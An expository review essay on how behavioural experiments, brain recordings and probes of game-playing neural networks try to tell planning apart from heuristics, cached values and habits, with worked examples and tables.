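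Even an ordinary model-free agent, which ignores transitions, can look like a planner in the simplified task because of a flaw in the simplest analysis. Suppose the agent makes right and wrong first choices equally often. A win after a common transition then follows a right choice 80% of the time, but a win after a rare transition follows a right choice only 20% of the time. The agent usually already had a stronger preference for its choice when that choice was right, so it is more likely to repeat the choice after a win that follows a common transition. Akam and colleagues confirmed that researchers can correct for this by including whether the choice was right in the analysis. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that small changes to the design can make a purely model-free agent produce the pattern that researchers usually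 attribute to planning.

A better design can exclude some rules. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the transitions sometimes reverse, so that A usually leads to blue and B to green. The rule "if blue is better, choose B" then gives the wrong answer, while a planner only has to update its model. An agent could use a separate rule for each combination of the better screen and the current transitions, but it would then have to keep track of where A and B lead. That information would amount to a small world model, even if the agent never used it to simulate a choice.

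These worries apply more to animals than to people doing the original task. Animals often train for thousands of trials, which gives them time to learn such rules. People usually do a few hundred trials after hearing how the task works. The four rules also produce only a weak version of the planner's pattern in the original task, where a win is weaker evidence of which screen is better. But the latent-state agent still looks much like a planner in that task.

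Training can also produce this behaviour in a neural network. Wang and colleagues (2018) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries information from one trial to the next, on a version of the two-step task. They then froze the network's connections, and its choices still showed the planner's pattern, so it must have adapted to wins and losses through its activity alone. It might have learned to plan, or to track which screen was better and apply a fixed rule, as the latent-state agent does. Either way, a model-free training method can produce an agent that doesn't behave like a cacher.

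### Planning with the wrong model

Planning can also look like caching. Suppose the woman who chose A and landed on the blue screen wrongly thinks that the two symbols have swapped destinations. If she wins there, she will choose A again to get back to blue. A cacher would make the same choice, but the woman planned hers using a mistaken model.

Akam and colleagues' simulations include such an agent, a planner that updated its estimates of the transition probabilities too quickly. Its choices depended more on whether it had just won than on the combination of winning and a rare transition, so an experimenter who saw only those choices would give the planner a large weight for caching.

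In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) tested whether this happens in people. When they gave more detailed instructions, in the form of a story, participants chose mainly as a planner would, with little or no sign of simple caching. In the preprint, they also report that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways, and argue that a simple split between model-based and model-free learning can't explain the results.

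This seriously weakens the 2011 finding of a 39% to 61% mixture. If explaining the rules better removes most of the apparent caching, the 61% probably included a good deal of confusion about the task. People may still cache values in other settings, since a task with clear rules and a few hundred trials gives them little reason to. Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that people's choices look like pure caching when they have to hold other things in memory.

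People who show the planner's pattern after good instructions may also be planning very little. Someone who understands the transitions could work out before the first trial that she should choose B after a win on blue, and then follow that rule. She would have used her model once, and every later choice would come from a heuristic.

### Storing where things lead

The successor representation is a middle ground between caching and planning. An agent stores how often it expects to visit each state in the future, and separately stores how rewarding each state is. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows how this allows choices that seem model-based to come from much the same kind of learning as cached values.

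Suppose a rat walks from a hall to a kitchen and from there to a pantry, where the trip ends. It counts each state at half weight for every step of delay. The successor representation is then a table of expected future visits:

| Starting in | Hall | Kitchen | Pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pantry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To get the value of a starting point, the rat multiplies each number in its row by the reward in that state and adds up the results. In symbols, as *Reward Bases* gives it,

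*M* = *I* + *γT* + *γ*²*T*² + … and *V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*) × *R*(*s′*)

Here *T* contains the probabilities of moving between states under the rat's current policy, *γ* is the weight for one step of delay (0.5 in this example), and *I* counts the rat's current state. If only the pantry has food, worth 8, the hall is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2.

If the rat learns that the food in the pantry is now worth 16, the value of the hall rises to 4 immediately. The rat passes this revaluation test without searching through possible routes, whereas a cacher fails it.

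Suppose someone then bricks up the pantry, and the rat discovers this after being carried straight to the kitchen. The rat corrects the kitchen's row, but the hall's row still contains 0.25 for the pantry, so the hall keeps its old value even though the rat can no longer reach food from there. The hall's row begins to change only after the rat walks from the hall to the kitchen again. A planner would combine the two steps and see that the hall had become worthless.

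An experimenter can therefore separate the three strategies by changing either the rewards or the route. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such a task. People first see two sequences of three pictures that end in different rewards. For example, pictures 1, 3 and 5 lead to a reward of 10, and pictures 2, 4 and 6 to a reward of 1. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with one of two changes. Afterwards, they say whether they would rather start from picture 1 or picture 2.

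| What people see next | Planner | Successor representation | Cacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rewards: 3 → 5 → 1 and 4 → 6 → 10 | starts at 2 | starts at 2 | starts at 1 |
| Changed route: 3 → 6 → 1 and 4 → 5 → 10 | starts at 2 | starts at 1 | starts at 1 |

The last number in each sequence is the reward. Starting at picture 2 is now the right choice in both cases. An agent with a successor representation chooses wrongly when the route has changed, because it still expects picture 1 to lead to picture 5, which still comes before a reward of 10.

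Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found in two experiments that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. Neither pure planning nor pure caching predicts this difference. The difference suggests that people partly rely on stored predictions of where things lead, which Momennejad and colleagues describe as a subtler and more cognitive kind of habit. However, a planner would also adapt worse to a changed route if the new route were harder to remember than the new rewards. People may also combine stored predictions with some planning.

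An agent that uses the successor representation doesn't plan under the functional definition, because it never forms and evaluates a sequence of actions. Yet it predicts the future in some detail, and Kuperwajs and colleagues place the successor representation at one end of a continuum of planning methods, with simulation of one step at a time at the other. The agent also uses value estimates. Because it computes them when it needs them, it can respond to a changed reward, so such a response isn't enough to show that an agent searches through possible futures.

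The same doubt applies to the rats that explored a maze before it contained any reward. Researchers usually credit them with a map, but a rat that had stored a table of how often one corridor led to another would also learn faster once it found food. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models this kind of learning with the successor representation. Unlike a map of the corridors, such a table would depend on which way the rat usually turned while exploring.

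### Heuristics inside planning

Heuristics can guide planning as well as replace it, because a planner has to decide which possibilities to consider and when to stop, and it can use heuristics to do so. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an approach called resource rationality, which works out the best way to think given the mental operations people have and the time and effort these take. On this approach, planning is a series of decisions, and each mental step is worth taking only if it is likely to improve the final choice enough to justify the time and effort.

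Suppose someone can take one of two routes. She knows that the first is worth 5 points. The second is worth whatever is in one hidden spot, which is equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Looking helps only if the spot contains 10, because she would then gain 5 points by switching routes. This happens a quarter of the time, so looking is worth 1.25 points on average. If the time or effort of looking matters more to her than 1.25 points, she should take the first route without looking. If the first route were worth 10, nothing in the hidden spot could make her better off, so she should not spend any time or effort looking.

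Mental steps are hard to observe, so researchers working on this approach replaced them with mouse clicks. In their first experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web, where each spot held one of the four rewards above. Clicking on a spot revealed its reward but caused a three-second delay. At first people could click only on spots next to the start or to one they had already opened, so they had to look ahead in order. The researchers could then compare each person's clicks with those of a model that clicked and stopped at the best possible times.

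In this web, the best strategy was usually to keep exploring whichever route looked most promising so far. People did this with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They earned about five points more per trial than random clicking would have, and about one point less than was possible with the same number of clicks.

The researchers then changed where the important information was. There were eight environments in all, across four experiments with 777 people:

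- the original web;
- three sets of routes in which the largest gains and losses were in the first spot, anywhere, or in the last spot;
- three webs with similar differences, where people could click on any spot in any order;
- a road trip, in which people typed in the names of cities to see hotel prices.

People adapted to these differences. When the first spots mattered most, they compared the beginnings of several routes before going further. When the last spots mattered most, they followed a route to its end, and if they were free to click anywhere, they often looked at the end first. No single search heuristic predicts all these patterns.

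The researchers also compared the optimal model with 48 heuristic models. Each combined one of three search orders with a subset of four shortcuts: stopping once a route was good enough, stopping when one route was clearly ahead, ignoring routes that started badly, and looking only a few steps ahead. The optimal model predicted people's clicks better in seven of the eight environments, and still did so in six after the researchers gave the heuristic models more sophisticated stopping rules.

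People departed from the optimal model in one consistent way, by preferring to look forwards. In the web where rewards were similar everywhere and people could click anywhere, 92.4% of their clicks were on a spot whose predecessor they had already opened, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. This bias lowered their performance only slightly, and it makes sense outside the laboratory, where people often can't tell which situations they might reach until they have thought through the earlier steps.

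These experiments are strong evidence that people can look ahead selectively and sensibly. It is less clear that they do the same in their heads, where they have to remember what they have already considered. The optimal model is also an as-if description of how people choose what to think about. Calculating the best next click takes far more computation than choosing the route, and the researchers don't claim that people do it. They suggest that people may learn good planning strategies from experience. If so, people use a learned heuristic to choose what to think about next, and the thinking that follows is still planning.

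### Search and recognition in board games

Most of these tasks are far smaller than the problems people face outside the laboratory, so researchers also use games. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe work on 4-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play continues, far too many to search completely.

The researchers' model of how people play this game combines heuristics with search. It scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and giving each a weight. It then looks ahead from the most promising moves, drops moves with low scores, and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. Researchers fitted the model to players' moves and found that experts looked further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns than novices. Expertise in this game therefore seems to involve better search as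 well as better heuristics.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether search or pattern recognition matters more in chess. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched, but the stronger players were better at reconstructing positions from memory. This supports the view that experts mostly recognise familiar patterns. But some later experiments found that time pressure, or counting backwards while playing, hurt experts more than novices. If those conditions interfere with search but not recognition, experts must depend on search. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention a compromise in which players improve from novice to expert by searching better, and from expert to grandmaster by recognising more patterns.

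Stronger players also seem to know when planning is worthwhile. In an analysis of 12.5 million online games, players spent more time on positions where, according to a chess program, deeper search would improve the move, and this tendency was greater among stronger players. Quick moves in other positions may come from recognition alone. Kuperwajs and colleagues caution that no model yet describes the steps people take when planning in chess.

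### What behaviour can distinguish

When a heuristic and a plan recommend the same action, an experimenter can still try to tell them apart by looking at which decisions a person finds difficult. In *Decision heuristics in contexts integrating action selection and execution* (Dundon, Colas and colleagues, 2023), 53 people chose one of two boats and steered it to a dock, trying to use as little fuel as possible. Each boat could move in only three directions. A simple heuristic is to pick the boat with a direction closest to the straight line to the dock. A planner would compare the zigzag routes each boat would have to take.

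Both methods led to the same choice of boat on every trial, but different trials were difficult for each method. If the boats' angles were almost equal, someone using the heuristic should have hesitated, even if one boat had a much better route. Dundon and colleagues classified 14 people as heuristic users and 19 as planners, based on their choices and response times. The heuristic users chose and steered better on average. The other 20 people fitted neither description, which shows that a comparison between two strategies can miss what people are doing.

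Behaviour can therefore rule out a strategy that predicts different choices, response times or clicks. The overtrained rats weren't acting on the current value of the food. In the two-step task, ordinary caching can't explain why people responded differently to wins after rare transitions, once the analysis corrects for their earlier preferences. Behaviour can't exclude a strategy that nobody has thought to compare, or distinguish between strategies that predict the same behaviour in every condition tested.

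It also gives little information about when a person used a model. Kuperwajs and colleagues report evidence that people simulate possible futures when a reward arrives and during rests between trials, as well as while choosing. Someone who wins on the blue screen might work out then that B is now the better choice and store the answer. She would make the same next choice as someone who worked it out just before choosing, but only the second person would be planning at decision time.

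## Brain recordings and the question of stored values

Revaluation tests can't distinguish the cacher from the habit rat, although only the cacher stores a numerical estimate of how good the left arm is. Researchers have therefore looked for such estimates in the brain. Economists mostly treat utility as a summary of preferences, whereas many neuroscientists who study economic choice assume that the brain computes a value for each option and then compares the values.

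### Cells that track the value of juice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices. They varied the amounts, so they could work out from a monkey's choices how much it liked one juice compared with the other. In an example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), a monkey is as likely to take one portion of grape juice as three of apple, which means it values grape three times as much as apple.

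The activity of 54% of the cells varied with what was on offer. Fewer than 5% responded to the position of the juices or to the monkey's movement. In a later paper, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad describe three types of response. If one portion of apple has a value of 1, cells of each type would track the following quantities:

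| On offer | Monkey usually takes | Value of the grape on offer | Value of the chosen juice | Taste of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape, 2 apple | grape | 3 | 3 | grape |
| 1 grape, 5 apple | apple | 3 | 5 | apple |
| 2 grape, 5 apple | grape | 6 | 6 | grape |

A cell that tracks the value of the grape juice on offer might only be tracking its amount, since the two rise together. A cell that tracks the value of the chosen juice is better evidence of a common scale, because it responds about equally to one portion of grape and three of apple. But its activity depends on which juice the monkey picks, so it may result from the decision rather than contribute to it.

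Experiments with mixed rewards avoid some of this ambiguity. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes monkeys choosing between bundles of two rewards. A single cell responded similarly to two bundles that the monkey liked equally, even though the bundles contained different amounts of juice. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys consume rewards that they tired of at different rates. The cells' responses followed the fall in how much the monkeys wanted each reward.

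### Dopamine and errors in prediction

Cells in the midbrain that release dopamine respond with a burst of activity when a monkey unexpectedly gets juice. If a light regularly comes on before the juice, the burst gradually shifts to the light, and the juice no longer causes one. If the juice then fails to arrive, activity drops below its normal level at the time the juice was due.

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague explained this pattern as an error in predicted reward:

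*δ* = *r* + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s′*) is the value of the new state and *V*(*s*) is the value of the previous one. Suppose the juice is worth 8 and the monkey has learned that the light predicts it. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the error is 0 + 8 − 0 = 8. When the juice arrives, the error is 8 + 0 − 8 = 0, and if it doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 8 = −8. The cacher at the fork learns from the same kind of error.

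A missing reward can cause a prediction error only if the brain expected the reward, so these recordings are good evidence that brains hold some estimate of future reward. They are weaker evidence that animals choose by comparing such estimates. Hayden and Niv (2021) point out in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that actor-critic learning uses prediction errors without storing a value for each action. The critic stores only the value of each situation, averaged over what the animal tends to do there. Some researchers think parts of the brain learn this way.

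### Stimulating and silencing the area

Researchers have directly altered activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to find out whether that activity affects choices. One experiment, *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, relied on the fact that cells tracking an offer's value adjust to the range of values available. Suppose a cell's activity rises by 20 spikes per second over the whole range. If values run from 0 to 10, each unit of value adds 2 spikes per second, but if they run from 0 to 5, each unit adds 4. An electric current that adds 4 spikes per second should therefore raise the apparent value by 2 units in the wider range and by 1 unit in the narrower range.

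The current biased the monkeys' choices in a way that depended on the range, which suggests it changed how valuable the offers seemed. The strongest current, 125 microamps, also made choices more variable when the researchers applied it during the second of two offers. But a current that strong might have affected fibres leading to other parts of the brain.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, repeated the test with only 5 to 15 microamps. They stimulated the area during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second offer in 42. Choices became more variable only with stimulation during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two. The current didn't change how many portions of one juice were worth a portion of the other. It also didn't raise the error rate, slow the monkeys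 down or make them more likely to repeat their last choice. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison of values without changing the values themselves.

This is good evidence that the area contributes to these choices. It is less conclusive about what the monkeys were comparing, because the researchers assumed that such a decision compares two signals for value. A current that interfered with some other way of comparing the juices could also have made the monkeys' choices more variable.

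Silencing the area has given conflicting results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that it severely disrupted mice's choices between juices. According to Ballesta and colleagues, the mice fell back on simple habits, such as repeating their last choice or always licking on the same side. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the inner part of the area in rats and found no effect on their choices. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The silencing disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task, so it wasn't too weak to have an effect.

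Animals may need the orbitofrontal cortex for some decisions about value but not others. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals can do without it when they have directly experienced the values involved. They describe an alternative view on which the area represents the structure of a task and helps predict outcomes, including how valuable they will be. On that view, it would be more like part of a world model than a store of values.

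In another experiment, researchers recorded from the area and silenced it in rats doing a task designed to separate learning from choosing. The results suggest that its value signals inform a learning process elsewhere in the brain rather than directly driving choice. Monkeys comparing new combinations of juice on every trial may use the same area differently.

### What else the signals could be

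Hayden and Niv define value narrowly, as a single number for how much an item is worth. The number is on a scale shared by every kind of good, and it doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that brains can compute such numbers when necessary, but doubt that animals normally choose this way.

One of their objections is that many other things vary with value. A monkey pays more attention to a large offer of its favourite juice, gets more excited and moves more vigorously to obtain it. Brain activity that correlates with any of these will also correlate with value. The satiety experiment doesn't rule out these explanations, because a monkey that is tired of a juice probably pays less attention to it too.

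Hayden and Niv also argue that much of the activity is relative to the alternatives on offer. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. When researchers present two offers in turn, responses to the second often reflect the difference in their values. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports many cells that responded this way. Such a signal looks like the result of a comparison, but it doesn't show what the brain compared.

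Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's later experiment partly answers this objection, because most of the responses they recorded to a juice stayed the same whichever other juice was available. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of values doesn't change monkeys' preferences, although it changes how strongly cells respond to each unit of value. The brain must therefore correct for the range somewhere between these cells and the choice. On this view, the cells do represent value, but a researcher has to know the range to read it from their activity.

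A cell could also seem to encode value when it only encodes which option is present. Suppose a cell responds to three rewards with three arbitrary strengths. Two of the six possible orders match the order of value, one forwards and one backwards, so a third of such cells would appear to track value by chance. Hayden and Niv note that some cells do fire less as value rises and that most show no relationship with it. But this explanation works much less well when there are many offers, because with six the chance of a match falls to 2 in 720.

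An even more basic difficulty is that researchers infer values from choices. People and animals can come to prefer an item merely because something drew their attention to it, even though it is worth no more to them than before. To show that a cell tracks value rather than preference, a researcher would need a case where the two differ, but there is no way to measure value independently of choice in such a case.

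### Choosing by comparison

If the brain doesn't keep a common scale of value, it must compare different kinds of things in some other way. Vlaev, Chater and colleagues reviewed theories of how the brain compares options in *Does the brain calculate value?* (2011). The theories range from those in which the brain values each option separately and takes the best to those in which choice depends directly on comparisons, sometimes without any value.

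Decision by sampling is a comparison theory. Someone considering a €4 coffee recalls a few other prices, say €2, €3, €3.50 and €5. Three of the four are lower, so the coffee seems expensive. After a week in a city where coffee costs €6, €4 seems cheap to her. Each time, she ranks the price among those she remembers, without consulting a fixed scale of what money is worth to her.

People may also compare options one feature at a time. Hayden and Niv mention laboratory studies in which participants could choose what information to look at. A participant comparing flats, for example, would look at the rent of every flat before moving on to size, instead of finding out everything about one flat and giving it a total score.

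A swarm of bees chooses a nest site without any bee working out the site's overall value. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four of these features, and not very accurately. Scouts that find a good site attract others to it, and support for one site builds up until the swarm chooses it. A measurement of how strongly a scout signals would correlate weakly with the site's overall value, even though no scout has assessed that value.

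These examples show that some sensible choices don't require common-scale values, but not how often people do without them. Hayden and Niv rely partly on the priority heuristic, which Moscati regards as just another as-if model. A person who compares flats feature by feature also has to decide whether €100 less rent makes up for a smaller kitchen, and a common scale is one way to do that.

### Learning without stored values

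An agent can learn from rewards without keeping any estimate of how large they are. Policy gradient methods adjust the agent's tendencies directly to increase its expected reward.

Suppose a rat can press a left lever that delivers a pellet with probability 0.8 or a right lever that delivers one with probability 0.2. It stores one number for its tendency to press each lever, *h*(left) and *h*(right). The probability of pressing left is

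*π*(left) = *e*^*h*(left) / (*e*^*h*(left) + *e*^*h*(right))

so equal tendencies give each lever a 50% chance. In the simplest rule, which goes back to work by Williams in 1992, pressing a lever and getting a reward *r* changes the tendencies as follows:

- The tendency to press that lever rises by *α* × *r* × (1 − its probability).
- The tendency to press the other lever falls by *α* × *r* × (the other lever's probability).

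The learning rate *α* sets the size of the steps. Suppose it is 0.2, a pellet counts as a reward of 1, and both tendencies start at 0. If the rat presses left and gets a pellet, *h*(left) rises by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 and *h*(right) falls by 0.1. The rat then has about a 55% chance of pressing left next time. Two pellets would have doubled both changes, and the tendencies would have stayed at 0 if the rat had received no pellet.

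At the start, the rat presses left and gets a pellet on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of trials, and presses right and gets one on 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. *h*(left) therefore rises by an average of 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03 per press. The rat gradually shifts towards pressing left, although by chance it can shift towards pressing right for a while.

Neither tendency is an estimate of 0.8 or 0.2. The gap between the tendencies keeps growing as long as the rat keeps getting pellets from the left lever, and once the gap reaches 4, the rat presses left 98% of the time. If the levers delivered pellets half as often, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, the rat would still come to prefer the left one, only more slowly. Someone who saw only the final tendencies couldn't work out how often either lever delivered a pellet.

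The habit rat at the fork could also learn this way. After food lost its worth, a left turn would bring no reward, and under the simplest rule the rat's tendencies would stay the same. They would change only through its rare right turns, when it found water and became more likely to go right again. A common improvement is to subtract the average reward from *r*, so that a turn that brings less than the average becomes less likely. But that average is itself a stored value estimate, even though there is only one for the whole situation and the rat uses it only for learning.

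Engineers train artificial agents with similar rules. When a task has many steps, the rule can strengthen each action in proportion to all the reward that came after it. Learning this way is slow because the rule also strengthens bad moves that happen to be followed by reward, but it lets an agent learn from distant rewards without estimating the value of any state.

### Evidence for learning tendencies

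In *Value-free reinforcement learning* (2021), Bennett, Niv and Langdon argue that such rules explain some behaviour and brain activity more simply than stored values do. Hayden and Niv describe two experiments that support this.

In a 2011 experiment by Li and Daw, people chose between two options and then saw what each would have paid. Their choices and brain activity suggested that a good result for one option also counted against the other, as it would if they were learning which to prefer. If they had stored a separate value for each option, each result would have updated only the value of the option it came from.

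Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn about one pair of options that sometimes won money and another pair that sometimes lost it. Suppose the worse option in the winning pair pays €1 a quarter of the time, an average gain of 25 cents, and the better option in the losing pair costs €1 a quarter of the time, an average loss of 25 cents. When people later had to choose between options like these, they tended to take the one that lost money. They had learned to choose that option within its own pair and to avoid the other within its pair.

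Value learning can explain this mistake if people store how much better or worse each option was than the average for its pair. Hayden and Niv say that it can't, which is true of values on a fixed scale. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a common scale than against stored values in general.

### Habits formed by repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed an even simpler account in *Habits without values* (2019). In their model, an action becomes habitual because the animal repeats it, whether or not it brings a reward. Each time the animal acts in a situation, the strength of that action moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and the strengths of the others move the same fraction of the way towards 0. If the fraction is a tenth, a habit of turning left that starts at 0 has a strength of 0.1 after one left turn and 0.19 after two.

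The cacher's number for left grew in the same way, but only because there was food. Without food, the number falls, while the habit keeps getting stronger as long as the rat keeps turning left. This could explain why overtrained rats continue to press a lever for food they no longer want.

But repetition alone can't find the better arm, since it would strengthen a useless action as much as a useful one. In the model, a separate goal-directed system initially leads the animal to good actions, and the habit then takes over. The habits contain no values, but the animal may have needed values to form good habits. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a more traditional theory in which reward helps form the habit itself, because the link between a situation and an action forms faster when the action is rewarded.

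### Stored values or stored sequences

Habits might also consist of sequences of actions. Someone decides to tie her shoelaces, then carries out the steps without considering each one. Dezfouli and Balleine argued that people plan which sequence to start, and that these sequences produce the behaviour that looks like caching in the two-step task.

Suppose a woman decides at the start of a trial to choose A and then the left symbol, whichever screen comes up. She lands on the blue screen through a rare transition and wins. Because she acted automatically, she may notice only that the sequence led to a win. She then repeats it, and so chooses A again, as a cacher would.

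*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports two experiments that test this explanation. In the first, 96 people played for between −5 and 5 points instead of winning or losing, and the final screen showed which of the four second-stage symbols they had chosen. Someone who planned her sequences could now easily learn that, for example, the left symbol on the blue screen was worth 4 points, and would start with B because B usually led to the blue screen. People did plan to some extent, but they were also more likely to repeat their first choice after a higher score, even when they had reached the screen by a rare transition.

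People also used sequences of actions. When they repeated their first choice after a good result, they tended to repeat their second choice too, even if a different screen came up. They repeated it especially quickly, as one would expect if they were acting automatically.

In the second experiment, which analysed data from 197 people, each first choice led to the same red screen 20% of the time, so the points on that screen gave no information about which first choice was better. People were still more likely to repeat their first choice after a good score there. But scores on the red screen didn't affect their use of sequences, which suggests that they planned the sequences and learned about single actions in a simpler way. Mistaken beliefs about the task could also produce some of these results, though the researchers explained the transitions repeatedly and excluded anyone who said they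 didn't believe them.

These results count against the claim that sequences explain everything that looks like caching, but they don't show that people store values. A person who followed the policy-gradient rule would also repeat her first choice after a good score on the red screen, because the reward would have strengthened her tendency to make that choice.

### Rewards, stored values and calculations

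People sometimes use "value" for a reward that an agent learns from, for an estimate it stores, and for the result of a calculation it makes when choosing. An agent can have any of these without the others:

| Agent | Learns from a reward signal | Stores a value estimate | Calculates expected utility when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit formed by repetition | no | no | no |
| Simplest policy gradient | yes | no | no |
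| Actor-critic | yes | yes, for situations | no |
| Cacher | yes | yes, for actions | no |
| Planner | only if it must learn what outcomes are worth | not necessarily | yes |

To choose between the two levers, the cacher only compares two stored numbers, whereas a planner would multiply 0.8 and 0.2 each by a pellet's current value to it.

The dopamine recordings mainly support the idea that brains learn from reward signals and store some predictions of reward. Evidence that animals calculate expected utilities would have to come from activity at the moment of choice, which is why the cells in the orbitofrontal cortex have attracted so much attention.

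### What a correlation with value can show

If researchers could record the tendencies of the rat with the two levers, they would find a signal that was higher for the better lever and predicted the rat's choices. If they raised *h*(right) artificially, the rat would press the right lever more often. The signal would correlate with value and affect behaviour, although the rat stores no estimate of how much reward either lever gives.

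A correlation between brain activity and value shows that the activity carries information about value or something closely related to it. To show that the activity represents value, researchers have to look for properties that a tendency to choose an action wouldn't share. Hayden and Niv describe an actor choosing between four actions worth 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After learning, its tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0, whereas stored values would be equal for the last two actions and higher for the second than for the first.

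Hayden and Niv also propose testing whether neural responses to value are additive. If cells represent value on a common scale, their response to two 0.05 ml offers of juice, combined for the first time, should resemble their response to a single 0.10 ml offer. If cells instead encode the identity of each offer, this resemblance wouldn't be expected, because the animal would never have seen the combination before. The experiments with bundles come close to such a test, but Hayden and Niv knew of none that had carried it out directly.

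## Experiments inside game-playing neural networks

Brain recordings leave some doubt because researchers can observe only some of an animal's brain cells and can't alter them precisely. With an artificial neural network, a researcher can read every number the network computes, change one, and rerun exactly the same situation to see the effect. Researchers have used these methods to look for plans inside game-playing networks.

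### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid and must get every box onto a target. The usual research version has an eight-by-eight grid, four boxes and four targets. The player can't push two boxes at once or pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there for good. If that corner isn't a target, the level can't be solved. A box in a narrow corridor can also cut the player off from everything behind it. The effects of a bad push may not show until much later, which makes Sokoban a popular test of planning.

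In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a type of recurrent network that learns Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning and has no built-in search procedure. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Each layer keeps a grid in the shape of the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

Bush and colleagues trained a network of this type for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. It solved more of the harder levels when they made it stand still for a few steps before moving. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.7% gain when a DRC network receives the first view of the board ten times.

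A planner could use the extra ticks to improve its plan, but they might also help a network that doesn't plan, for instance by letting information spread further across the board. Behaviour alone couldn't show which explanation was right, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network.

### Reading routes from the network's activity

Bush and colleagues first guessed what a planner in this game might store. They chose two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". Both depend on what the network goes on to do, so the researchers had to let it finish each level to find the right answers.

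They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the network's activity. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for the relevant square and had 160 adjustable weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers. These probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself, so they weren't just computing the routes from scratch. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares hardly improved them, which suggests that the network stores its information about a square in the numbers for that square.

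If we draw the predictions on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows at first showed a box going down a corridor to the middle target. This route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor, so the player couldn't have got round it to push it the rest of the way. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked.

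When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it eventually did. Among versions of the network from the first 50 million steps of training, those with more accurate arrows tended to gain more from extra time.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a timed list of actions, such as "left in one step, up in two". Much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, predicted these actions only a little better than probes given the board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as directions tied to places on the board rather than as a timed list. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because the network could store the list in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

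### Forcing a longer route

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues changed the network's activity. For each answer, a probe learns a pattern of 32 weights. If the network uses the same pattern, adding the pattern for "never" to the activity at a square should make the network avoid that square.

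The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route, and a pattern pointing down the long route at its start. They counted the intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they used patterns of a similar size from probes with random weights.

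| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes. The random probes' results varied widely, so their averages are rough, but the trained probes did better in every layer.

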